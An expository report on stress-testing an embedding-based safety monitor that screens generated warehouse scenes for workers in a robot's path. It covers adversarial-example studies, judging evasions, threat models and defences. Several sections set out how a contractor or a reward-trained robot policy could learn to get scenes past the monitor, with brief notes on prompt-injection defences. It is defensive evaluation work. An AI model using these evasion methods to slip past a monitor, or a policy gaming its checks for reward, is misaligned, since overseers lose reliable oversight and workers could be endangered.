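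The searches also differ in where they start. Chen, Pan, Shaar and their colleagues all begin with a photograph and try to stay fairly close to it. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the object, its pose and the background stay mostly the same, and most of the change is in fine texture. None of these searches would move the worker behind a shelf or turn off a row of lamps. Their success rates therefore don't cover most of what a generator can do, and the methods that start from noise or text are a better model for the warehouse.

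The largest gap in these studies is that none of them lets anyone act in the scene, though the rotating objects come closest. Hu and colleagues average over camera positions, but a monitor that flags a whole session because of one frame is harder to evade than the average suggests. If a hidden worker escapes notice from 95% of viewpoints, and the robot passes through 20 independent ones, the worker goes unnoticed for the whole session only 36% of the time.

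However, a policy chooses the robot's route, and if it gets more reward from unflagged sessions, it can learn to approach the worker from angles that the monitor does not flag. A test for interactive worlds should therefore search over the robot's actions as well as the scene, and score each session by its most suspicious frame.

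## Telling a real evasion from a faulty test image

A scene that passes the monitor is an evasion only if it shows a worker in the robot's path. A newly composed scene has no original image to inherit a label from, so someone has to check whether the worker is there.

An attack that stays inside a norm ball can still change what an image shows, in photographs as well as handwritten digits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested a highly robust classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Under pixel attacks of up to 8/255, it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those images. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four gave the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of them,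 most of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

### How often a search changes the answer

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's own list. A valid image may look unrealistic or have a different label from the image the search started with. They had 220 people judge images from five tools that search for classifier errors. One of them, Sinvad, searches a generator's latent code. Among its house-number images on which the two judges agreed, 90% were valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit.

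*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) ran a similar check on newer generators, again with two judges per image. These are its results for Stable Diffusion with the larger of two search steps:

| Task | Images the classifier got wrong | Valid, according to both judges | Valid and still showing the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
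| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The confirmed share ranges from 4% for house numbers to 86% for pizzas. People confirmed slightly more, 87% to 89%, of the digits that Song and colleagues found by search. Because the share varies so much, a tester cannot correct the raw count by a fixed percentage and has to check each new combination of generator and task.

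Automatic validity checks are a poor substitute for human judges here. Riccio and Tonella tried two, which both measure how well a network trained on the original dataset can reconstruct an image. The checks matched human judgements of validity 78% of the time, but they accepted every ImageNet image, including four from Sinvad in which neither judge saw a real object. Neither check detects whether an image's label has changed.

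### What SCOOTER measured

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested a different claim, that people do not notice unrestricted attacks. Their definition starts from a photograph x that has one correct label and that the model f classifies correctly. An attack turns x into x′ without any norm limit on the pixels. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

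1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
2. The model gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. | average rating of x′ − average rating of x | ≤ Δ, where people rate how real or modified an image looks.

This definition is narrower than Song and colleagues', which has no third condition and does not require an original image. Fazlija and colleagues deliberately exclude images made from scratch.

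Their study covered six attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, so small pixel changes would rarely have fooled it. The 346 participants had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each saw 50 untouched photographs and 50 attacked ones in random order, and rated each one from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

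Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the two sets of ratings are close. If an ordinary significance test found no difference, the images might look alike or the study might be too small. In the equivalence test, an attack passes only if the data reject both the hypothesis that real photographs score more than 0.2 above attacked ones and the hypothesis that they score more than 0.2 below. Suppose the measured gap is 0.05. The attack passes if the standard error is 0.05, because the gap is then three standard errors inside the nearer limit, but fails if the standard error is 0.2, which puts the gap less than one standard error inside. The tolerance of 0.2 came from simulations with random groups of 50 participants, in which the average rating of untouched photographs varied by nearly that much.

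| Attack | What it mainly changes | Success against the model | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap | Attacked images GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation of the whole image | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | Colour of some regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| NCF | Colour of each region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
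| DiffAttack | Latent code, with most visible changes in the background | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | Sharper edges, deformed background | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | Nearly the whole picture | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

The first three attacks change colours and the last three use diffusion models. All six failed the equivalence test. A failed test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a difference, but the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance. A seventh study, of an attack built to transfer between models, found a gap of 1.01. The participants knew that some images were modified and had just practised spotting edits, so a casual viewer would probably notice less.

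GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each image on the same scale. It gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating and caught about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. It did worst on AdvPP, which was also the hardest for people. A full screening costs about $5 per attack, compared with about $293 for a human study. GPT-4o could therefore reject an attack cheaply, but human judges were still needed for any attack it didn't reject.

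Standard image-quality measures did worse than GPT-4o. The Fréchet distance between DINOv2 embeddings ranked NCF best of the six and AdvPP worst, while humans ranked AdvPP best and NCF worst. Sample size may explain part of this, since the distance tends to be larger for small samples and AdvPP had only about 240 successful images, compared with NCF's 2,700. Even so, an embedding distance is a poor check on evasions of an embedding monitor, because it could fail on the same images as the monitor.

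### Are the published success rates inflated?

On this evidence, unrestricted attacks that claim to be invisible are much weaker than their success rates suggest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), which describes a contest run by Chen, Mao and colleagues, also shows how far a machine score can mislead. In the final, five people compared each successful image with its original. An image scored zero if most of them thought its meaning had changed, and otherwise scored according to its visual quality. Of the five best teams, the one with the lowest success rate in both earlier, machine-scored rounds came second.

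However, SCOOTER's ratings do not show that the attacked images had lost their labels, because participants rated only how modified each image looked, without naming what it showed. A recoloured lizard probably keeps its label. This is less certain for ACA's output, which Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. The two studies of test generators give stronger evidence that success rates are inflated, because their judges named what they saw.

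Imperceptibility is the wrong test for a generator because its scenes have no original to compare against, and every scene in the company's training set is synthetic anyway. If a worker is standing in an aisle that has turned magenta, the ordinary driving exercise still rewards the robot for carrying on. In SCOOTER's results, NCF was the easiest attack to see and by far the most effective against a robust model. This is bad for the company because a search that allows visible changes can use ones like these.

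A scene is a real evasion if it has the target property and the company's process would accept it for training. Whether the process would accept it depends on what else checks the scene. Suppose a scene shows a worker whose legs merge into a pallet. If no other check would remove it, the robot will train on it and get a reward for driving at something shaped like a person, even though a tester might want to discard the scene as a generator error. The tester should exclude a scene as unusable only if a check the company actually runs would reject it.

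Perceptibility matters if staff review a sample of the scenes by eye. SCOOTER's definition can be adapted to this case because it compares attacked images with their source rather than with photographic realism. The company could mix searched scenes with ordinary generated ones, have people rate them, and test whether the searched ones stand out.

### Establishing what a scene shows

The company should write down the target property before the search begins, for example "any part of a person within one metre of the robot's planned route and less than ten metres ahead". The best evidence of whether a scene has this property depends on how the scene was made.

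| Source of the scene | Best evidence | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional simulator | The stored positions of the worker and robot | The worker may be completely hidden from the camera |
| World model that follows a simulator | The stored positions, plus a check that the frames show the worker there | The model may leave the worker out or draw them elsewhere |
| World model that follows a prompt | Several human judges | The prompt records what someone asked for, not what the model drew |

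*SIMA 2* (2025), which presents an agent for virtual worlds, follows a similar order to judge whether the agent has completed a task. It checks the environment's state where possible, uses programmed checks of on-screen text and other cues in commercial games, and otherwise has five people rate each video. For worlds made by Genie 3, it reports only a qualitative assessment.

The company should use the simulator's stored positions to determine whether a worker is present, even when human judges disagree. If the simulator places a worker behind netting and five people overlook them, the scene still has the target property, and a monitor that passes it has failed. If no frame shows any part of the worker, no image monitor could have caught the scene. The company should count such scenes separately, since they are still dangerous but detecting them requires a different sensor or a check on the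 simulator's state.

Where there is no stored state, five judges should each watch the clip alone, with the robot's route drawn on the floor. They should not see the prompt or the monitor's verdict, or know whether a search produced the scene. Each judge answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether the scene has the target property. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of their judges to agree before they accepted that an image's label had changed. With five judges, that means at least four must agree. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least four will be right on 92% of scenes and at least four will be wrong on fewer than one in 2,000, which leaves about 8% unresolved.

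Without an "unclear" option, judges have to guess, and the results don't separate their guesses from confident answers. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of image generators, had three people label each of 300 images and let them answer "unclear". Its automatic labeller matched people on object colour in 91.2% of the clear cases, but in only 79.3% of all cases if the unclear ones count as errors. The company should also report its results both with unclear cases excluded and with them counted as errors.

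The judges should also see control scenes, made from the same prompts without any search and mixed in at random. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, half the digits each person saw were unmodified, and every judge gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, so careless judging is unlikely to explain the disagreements over altered digits. Some of the control scenes should come from a conventional simulator, where the right answer is known, so that the company can measure the judges' error rate.

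A vision-language model can reduce the work of checking images. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated images. But on 117 questions that required evidence grounding, the judge agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when it skipped that step. *GenPuzzle* (2026) has its automatic judge flag uncertain images for human review and concludes that such a judge should not fully replace people.

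The serious mistake for the company would be a judge that misses the worker, because the company would then exclude a real evasion from the count as a generator error. Older checkers often make this kind of mistake. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 generated images that an older automatic checker had marked as failing their prompts, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. A vision-language model may also miss the same worker as the monitor if it relies on a similar CLIP-type encoder. People should therefore look at every scene the model marks for removal.

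### From 100 apparent evasions to 52

In an example with invented numbers, the company searches a prompt-driven world model for scenes with a worker in the robot's path, and stops when 100 of them have passed the monitor. For comparison, it makes 1,000 scenes from the same prompts without a search, and 100 of those also pass. Five judges look at all 200 passing scenes.

| | Searched scenes that passed | Unsearched scenes that passed |
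|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| No person in the path (generator mistake) | 22 | 66 |
| Unclear | 18 | 16 |
| Person in the path, but another check rejects the scene | 8 | 2 |
| Confirmed failures of the monitor | 52 | 16 |

The search found 52 confirmed evasions. If all 18 unclear scenes also had a worker in the path and passed the other checks, the total would be 70. A researcher who claims that an attack works should report 52. The company is deciding whether to rely on the monitor, so it should plan for 70 until someone has settled the unclear scenes.

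The unsearched column shows why raw counts can mislead even without an adversary. Of its 100 apparent failures in 1,000 scenes, the judges confirm only 16. In most of the others, the generator left out the worker or put them to one side, so the monitor was right to pass the aisle. A better monitor would miss fewer workers but still pass the empty aisles, so generator mistakes would make up an even larger share of its apparent failures.

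## Writing a threat model that fits a generator

A threat model sets out what an adversary wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they have. A count of evasions means little unless the company states what the searcher could do. For example, a contractor who can reword a prompt ten times will find fewer evasions than one who can run a copy of the monitor for a week.

Research on norm balls mostly takes its threat model from convention. The attacker receives a random test image, changes each pixel by at most ε, and wins if the model misclassifies the result. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found these rules in well over fifty papers. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep changes invisible, but found no convincing one.

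### Five questions about the adversary

**What does the adversary want?** Some attackers need a particular error, while others will accept any. The warehouse monitor has only two verdicts, so the error that matters is passing a scene with a worker in the robot's path. Knowing the attacker's goal also shows whether the monitor is the weak point. Papers on small perturbations often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over. Similarly, if the contractor can copy scenes straight into the training folder, the company should restrict access to the folder before buying a better encoder.

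A threat model states what the adversary knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model and its training data. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. The contractor probably knows something in between, because many monitors put a private classifier on top of a public encoder.

A threat model should specify what the attacker may do, including which starting point they may use. An attacker who has to work from a particular image has far less freedom than one who can choose the image or make a new one.

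**Who moves first?** In practice the company installs its monitor first and the contractor adapts to it, so the company has no fixed distribution of scenes to train the monitor on. It would have one if the contractor had to settle on a method before the monitor was built, because the company could then train on samples from that method. Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors of adversarial images, and Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules about the order of moves might have prevented the cycle of publishing detectors and breaking them.

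A threat model should state whether the company and the contractor will keep adapting to each other, as spammers and the makers of spam filters have for decades. If the company updates its monitor every month, it can learn little from a test of one version about how quickly the contractor will get past the next.

### Five sets of permitted inputs

Gilmer and colleagues divide attackers' options into five action spaces:

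| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Warehouse version |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can see | Faint noise on one stored frame |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | The same worker in the same aisle, under different light |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | Any scene that a reviewer would find ordinary |
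| Content-constrained input | Any input with the required content | Any scene with a person in the robot's path |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Any frames, including pure noise |

One example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. An automatic system compares streams with the original broadcast and shuts down copies. The streamer can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice these changes but won't mind, as long as they can follow the fight. The streamer therefore has to preserve the content but has no reason to hide the changes.

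The contractor has more freedom than the streamer, who must show one particular fight. The contractor can show any aisle with any worker in the robot's path, so this is a case of content-constrained input, like email spam. If staff look at a sample of the scenes, the contractor's scenes must also look ordinary.

Readers cannot infer a paper's action space from the word "unrestricted" in its title. The 2021 ImageNet contest run by Chen and colleagues had "unrestricted" in its name, but entrants had to start from a given photograph and keep its meaning, so it tested content-preserving perturbations.

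### What a norm ball models

A norm ball suits an attacker who receives a finished frame and must not visibly change it. For example, the attacker might be able to tamper with stored frames before the monitor reads them, at a company that compares the frames with their originals. The tester then needs no judges and can easily keep a gradient search inside the ball.

A defence built against small pixel changes can fail completely against an attacker who only has to preserve the content. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3, which nobody had broken within that limit. When they changed only background pixels, leaving the digit and a narrow margin around it alone, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six queries needed to find one and no access to the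 model's weights. Handwritten digits are much simpler than warehouse scenes, but a generator can just as easily add a strip light or a stack of pallets behind a worker.

The attacker may not need to alter any images, only to submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. A contractor who keeps pressing "generate" is doing the same. Norm-bounded training often raises the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

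### A ball in perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced pixel distance with an estimate of how different two images look to people. They used LPIPS, a distance computed from the activations inside an image classifier. At each position in each layer, the method scales the vector of activations to length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector v(x). The distance is

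d(x, x′) = ‖v(x) − v(x′)‖₂

To check this against human perception, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They then compared the share of people who saw a difference with the average LPIPS distance for each kind and strength of attack. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier.

Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the search may use any image x̃ with d(x̃, x) ≤ ε. Pulling an image back into this ball is harder than pulling it back into a norm ball, so the training search subtracts a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε), from the quantity it maximizes.

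The table gives results on ImageNet-100. The five attacks are L∞ noise, L2 noise, JPEG changes, small spatial warps and recolouring, and an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all five. The last column shows results under the researchers' own strongest attack within a perceptual ball.

| Training | Clean accuracy | All five attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
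| Normal | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| A random choice of attack at each step | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training did best against the five attacks without training on any of them, but it lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points. It suits defending against an attacker who can warp or recolour an image but has to keep the changes from being noticed when the image is seen beside the original. The last column shows that the problem is far from solved even for that attacker.

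For a generator, the perceptual ball has the same basic flaw as the norm ball, because it needs an original image. It also excludes visible changes, such as a bright patch stuck on a wall.

A perceptual ball around the empty aisle can even include the aisle with a worker in it. Activations are never negative after the usual ReLU step, so the scaled vectors at one position can differ by at most √2. If a distant worker alters 2% of the positions in each of five layers, the squared distance from the empty aisle is at most 5 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.2, and the distance is at most 0.45. Laidlaw and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 in their CIFAR-10 tests. A monitor trained to be stable at that limit would learn to treat the aisle as the same with or without the worker. A closer worker would alter more positions and could fall outside the ball.

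### Listed changes and a second embedder

A company can instead list the changes it expects, such as haze, camera tilt and netting, and set a maximum strength for each, much as ImageNet-UA does for photographs. A list works well when the changes come from known equipment or weather, and it lets the company say exactly what a test covered. Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving some families of changes out of training to estimate how a defence handles unfamiliar ones.

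An adversary has no reason to use only the attacks listed in a threat model. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model on whichever of four listed attacks did the most damage to each image. The model withstood all four on 21.4% of images, but its accuracy was 1.1% under their perceptual attack, which was not on the list.

Another option is to let a second encoder decide which scenes mean the same thing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, develop this idea for text, where pixel distance has no equivalent. Their attacker rewrites a sentence about finance to fool a sentiment classifier. The rewrite x′ must stay close to the original x under a reference embedder e_P:

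‖e_P(x′) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η

Within that limit, the attacker tries to move the embedding inside the target classifier as far as possible. For small changes, written as a vector u, the squared movement is about uᵀAu in the target and uᵀBu in the reference. The greatest movement in the target is then about

η · √λ*, where λ* = max over u of uᵀAu / uᵀBu

In the warehouse, the target would be the monitor's encoder. Suppose recolouring a vest moves the monitor's embedding by 0.5 and the reference embedding by 0.1, and no other change has a higher ratio of monitor movement to reference movement. Then λ* is 25, and an adversary with a limit of η = 0.2 can move the monitor's embedding by up to 1.0.

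This measure is useful for finding changes to which the monitor overreacts. It fails when the reference embedder does not register a change, because the denominator is then zero and the ratio has no upper limit. For example, a reference embedder that ignored where people stand would register no change if a worker moved from the shelf into the robot's path. The measure would also exclude most evasions by a generator, since a newly composed scene need not be close to any earlier one.

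### Everything the generator can produce

The most direct choice is to permit every scene the generator can make. This matches what the contractor can actually do and needs no original image, but it also includes scenes irrelevant to the threat, such as empty aisles, sessions in which the worker is never visible, and black frames that are useless for training a robot. The set of scenes also changes when the company switches to a new generator or allows new kinds of edit, so the company has to state which version it tested.

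### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with almost no limit on the attacker. Defenders would submit models that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get the models' code and weights and could submit any image. An attack would succeed if all the human judges, at least three per image, saw one class and the model gave the other. The first defence to survive for 90 days with a prize on it would win half the prize pool.

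A model could abstain on every adversarial image, but the rules required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary images so that defenders couldn't submit models that always abstained. An embedding monitor could have a similar third verdict that sends a scene to a reviewer, with a limit on how often it can be used.

The contest's rules work for testing whether a model ever makes a confident mistake on an easy question. They are less suitable for the warehouse because the judges had to reject any image in which the object was partly hidden, cut off by the frame or smaller than half the picture. That would exclude images of most of the workers the company needs to worry about.

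The contest organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two within norm balls and one using rotations and shifts. A model that Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted in December 2019 scored 100% on all three, on the 80% of images where it was most confident. According to the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page, the organisers were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates that notice to April 2020 and the last change to the code to September 2020. There appears to be no record that the full contest opened. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had also shown that adding random noise and rounding the model's output would stop two of the three warm-up attacks.

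### A threat model for a generator

The best fit for a generator keeps the adversary's real controls and adds conditions on the scenes that result. Let z be whatever the adversary controls, such as a latent code, a prompt or a sequence of actions, and let G(z) be the scene the generator makes from it. An evasion is a z for which all three of these conditions hold:

1. T(G(z)) = 1: the scene has the target property.
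2. U(G(z)) = 1: the scene is still useful for its purpose.
3. M(G(z)) = pass: the monitor passes it.

The adversary gets N tries and some feedback r after each one, and can use everything it has learned so far to choose the next:

z_{i+1} = A(z₁, r₁, …, z_i, r_i), for i = 1, …, N − 1

A is the adversary's search method. The adversary succeeds if at least one of the N scenes meets all three conditions. In the streaming example, T means that the stream shows the fight and U means that viewers can follow it. In the warehouse example, T means that a worker stands in the robot's path and U means that the company's other checks would accept the scene for training.

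The other threat models are special cases with different controls and different ways of deciding T:

| Threat model | What the adversary chooses | Resulting input | What decides T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | x + δ | The label of x |
| Perceptual ball | δ with d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε | x + δ | The label of x |
| Listed changes | A type of change and its strength | x after the change | The label of x, up to a maximum strength |
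| Second embedder | x′ with ‖e_P(x′) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η | x′ | The label of x, if the reference embedder is right |
| Bird-or-bicycle contest | Any image | That image | Unanimous judges |
| Generator | A latent code, prompt or sequence of actions | G(z) | Stored positions or judges |

In the norm-ball case, x is a scene with a worker that the monitor flags. If ε is small enough, x + δ still shows the worker and is still useful, so T and U hold automatically and only M needs testing. The feedback is usually the gradient, and N is the number of search steps. A robust encoder is trained only for this case, where G(z) = x + δ.

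The norm ball is a special case of the formula, but a particular generator may be unable to make the images in it. The contractor may also have no way to add precise pixel noise. If the contractor can edit frames after generating them, z becomes a pair, the prompt and δ, and the contractor's options include every norm-bounded attack. A test of this stronger contractor should find at least as many evasions as a test with pixel changes alone. If it finds fewer, the search was too weak. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

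The choice of threat model also limits what a theorem can show. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, proves a bound for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions:

I(A*; A) + [ I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ] ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

Here A* is an expert's action, A is the model's action on an image X, and Ã is its action on the attacked image X̃. I measures how much two quantities reveal about each other, and H measures how varied the expert's actions are. The first term on the left is the model's capability, and the bracket is its robustness. Tai assumes changes within an L∞ ball and excludes attacks that change the distribution of X. The proof extends to a generator that alters an original image, but when a generator composes an aisle from a prompt, there is no X, so the bound does not cover the contractor.

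### Pressure without intent

A threat model can describe a process that has no intent. Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The formula above only requires a rule for choosing the next z from earlier feedback, and a training loop is such a rule.

Suppose one session in 1,000 with a worker in the path passes the monitor by luck, and each round of training doubles the odds of passing. The odds rise from 1 to 999 at the start to 1,024 to 999 after ten rounds, so just over half of these sessions then pass, even though nobody has tried to deceive the monitor.

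Training can reward the robot for passing the monitor even if the reward formula doesn't mention the monitor, because the monitor's result decides which exercise the robot gets. If the robot earns an average of ten points in ordinary driving and two in the stopping exercise, passing the monitor is worth eight points. The company should therefore compare the average reward of flagged and passed sessions before it concludes that its training loop puts no pressure on the robot to pass.

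A training loop has no information about the encoder and cannot plan around the monitor's purpose as a person could, but it may run thousands of sessions a day. Nothing pushes it toward changes that a reviewer would overlook, unless a reviewer's verdict affects the reward.

### Evasion by a whole batch

The company may also compare each batch of scenes with a reference set. The adversary then has to choose B scenes together, so that enough of them are evasions and the batch as a whole also passes:

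D( {φ(G(z₁)), …, φ(G(z_B))}, reference set ) ≤ τ

D is a distance between sets of embeddings, and τ is the company's threshold. If D is the Wasserstein distance and the rest of the batch matches the reference, k evasions that each lie a distance s from where they should be add at most ks/B to D, where B is the batch size. The contractor can therefore always hide τB/s of them. With a threshold of 0.01 and a batch of 10,000, the contractor can hide 100 evasions at a distance of 1, or 500 at a distance of 0.2.

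A batch test still makes the contractor's work harder. If every evasion relies on thick fog, the comparison will show that a large share of the batch is foggy, even if each scene passes on its own. The test works best against a method that does not adapt, since its scenes come from a fixed distribution. A contractor who learns the batch verdicts can mix in other scenes, but gets much less feedback than from verdicts on single scenes. A hundred batches of 1,000 scenes produce 100 verdicts instead of 100,000.

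A batch can also be harmful even when the monitor has judged every scene in it correctly. Suppose the monitor flags many harmless scenes in dim light, so the contractor stops making dim scenes. No scene in the batch is an evasion, but the robot never practises in a dim aisle. To prevent this, the company needs a separate condition on the batch, such as a minimum share of dim scenes.

### Is this adversary too strong to defend against?

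A critic might say that a threat model this broad is useless, because a generator can make so many scenes that one will always get through. Some evidence supports this. Gilmer and colleagues cite a synthetic dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong less than once in 100 million cases.

They also offer a way to answer the objection, which is to require that a threat model be non-trivial. No practical attack should always succeed, and neither should any practical defence. The attacker needs real limits but must still be able to do damage within them. The threat model for a generator can fail this requirement in four ways, each of which the company can correct:

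| Mistake | Why the result is trivial | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited tries | Any monitor that ever misses will eventually miss | State N |
| The worker may be invisible | Every image monitor fails | Require frames that show the worker |
| No limit on false alarms | A monitor that flags everything never misses | Cap the share of harmless scenes it may flag |
| Only copies of approved scenes count as useful | No attack can succeed | Accept whatever the company's process accepts |

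With these corrections, the company has to show only that finding an evasion takes more tries, knowledge or money than the adversary has, not that no evasion exists. Spam filters face an equally broad set of inputs, and none is perfect, but Gilmer and colleagues praise one designed to withstand deliberate misspellings, because spammers were actually using them. A narrower threat model would be easier to satisfy, but the contractor would not have to stay within its limits.

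### A specification for the warehouse

With invented but plausible numbers, the company's threat model might read as follows.

The target property is any part of a person within one metre of the robot's planned route and less than ten metres ahead, visible in at least 12 frames, or half a second of video. A scene is useful if it runs for the full two minutes and the company's other checks accept it. The monitor may flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The remaining terms differ between the contractor and the training loop:

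| | Contractor | Training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A fee for each accepted scene | A higher reward for the robot |
| Controls | A prompt of up to 200 words and the random seed | The robot's actions, in scenes that the company prompts |
| Outside the model | Editing frames or the monitor's files | Changing the prompts or the monitor |
| Knowledge | The public encoder, but not the classifier or threshold | Only what the reward reveals |
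| Feedback | "Pass" or "flag" for each scene | One reward per session, higher on average after a pass |
| Search budget per month | 4,400 scenes on the real monitor and 100,000 on a private copy of the encoder | 30,000 sessions |
| Order of moves | The company updates the monitor monthly, and the contractor adapts daily | The company updates the monitor monthly, and the policy changes nightly |
| Batch | 1,000 scenes per delivery, with one batch verdict | 1,000 sessions a day, with no batch verdict |

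The contractor has two search budgets because attempts on a private copy cost the company nothing and leave no trace in its logs. If a monthly update changes only the classifier, much of the contractor's work on the encoder will still be useful.

The company also needs to check the row on what lies outside the threat model against what it does in practice. Suppose it adds accepted scenes to the examples that its monitor treats as approved. Each evasion then makes similar scenes more likely to pass, so the contractor can change the monitor's behavior without touching its files. The company has to end this practice or list it among the things the contractor can control.

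The specification should also say how often the company expects each adversary to be present, because a defence that helps under attack may do harm at other times. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of cases. The same calculation applies to the pornography monitor that Croce and colleagues tested. Without an attack, FARE let through 1.0 percentage points more pornographic images than plain CLIP, but under a pixel attack it let through 70.4 points fewer. FARE was therefore the better choice if attacks made up more than 1.0/(1.0 + 70.4), or 1.4%, of cases. The contractor in the specification rewrites prompts and does not edit pixels, so the company cannot use the 70.4-point figure and has to measure FARE's benefit against searched prompts.

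## Choosing defences for that threat model

The contractor and the training loop both evade the monitor by finding scenes it misclassifies. The company can make the monitor harder to fool, but it should first ask whether it needs to judge the image at all, and whether it can remove the incentive to search for such scenes. Those last two measures help even if the encoder is weak.

### Checking the simulator's state

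When a conventional simulator supplies the scene, a program can read the stored positions of the worker and the robot and apply the company's definition of the target property to them. It flags a worker six metres ahead and 0.4 metres from the planned route, even in fog, in grey overalls or behind netting, but not a worker two metres to the side. Lighting, clothing and camera angle do not affect the result, so most of the contractor's controls become useless.

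The closest evidence for this kind of defence comes from text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language-model agent reads. The attacker rewords the instructions until they get past the defence, so retraining a detector only restarts the search. The two defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where each argument of a tool call may come from instead of detecting malicious text. A check on stored positions is only analogous to these defences, in that it depends on where a fact came from and not on how the scene looks.

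A state check covers only what the simulator records. A world model that follows a simulator may draw a worker whom the simulator never placed, and one that works from a prompt alone has no stored positions to check. The contractor could also import a figure of a worker and label it as a shelf. The company can close some of these gaps by allowing only human figures from its own object list and rejecting prompts that mention people. It still needs an image monitor to look for people whom the simulator did not place, but the contractor would have to get the generator to draw such a person before trying to hide them from the monitor. That extra step is a good reason to prefer a generator that follows a simulator, as NVIDIA's Cosmos models can, if the company has a choice.

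### Removing the reason to search

The contractor rewords prompts because the company pays only for scenes that pass. Flagged scenes are useful too, since they go to the exercise that teaches the robot to stop. If the company paid the same fee for both, the contractor would gain nothing by evading the monitor. This works as long as the company can use both kinds of scene. If it urgently needs 1,000 clear aisles, the contractor again has a reason to evade the monitor.

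The training loop has a similar remedy. In the earlier example, passing the monitor earned the robot an average of eight extra points. Adding eight points to every stopping session removes that average advantage without changing which behaviour earns the most within the session. The company has to recalculate the bonus as the policy improves, because if ordinary driving later earns two points more, passing the monitor is again worth two points. Even when the averages are equal, passing can still earn more in particular scenes, so the bonus reduces the pressure to evade the monitor but doesn't remove it.

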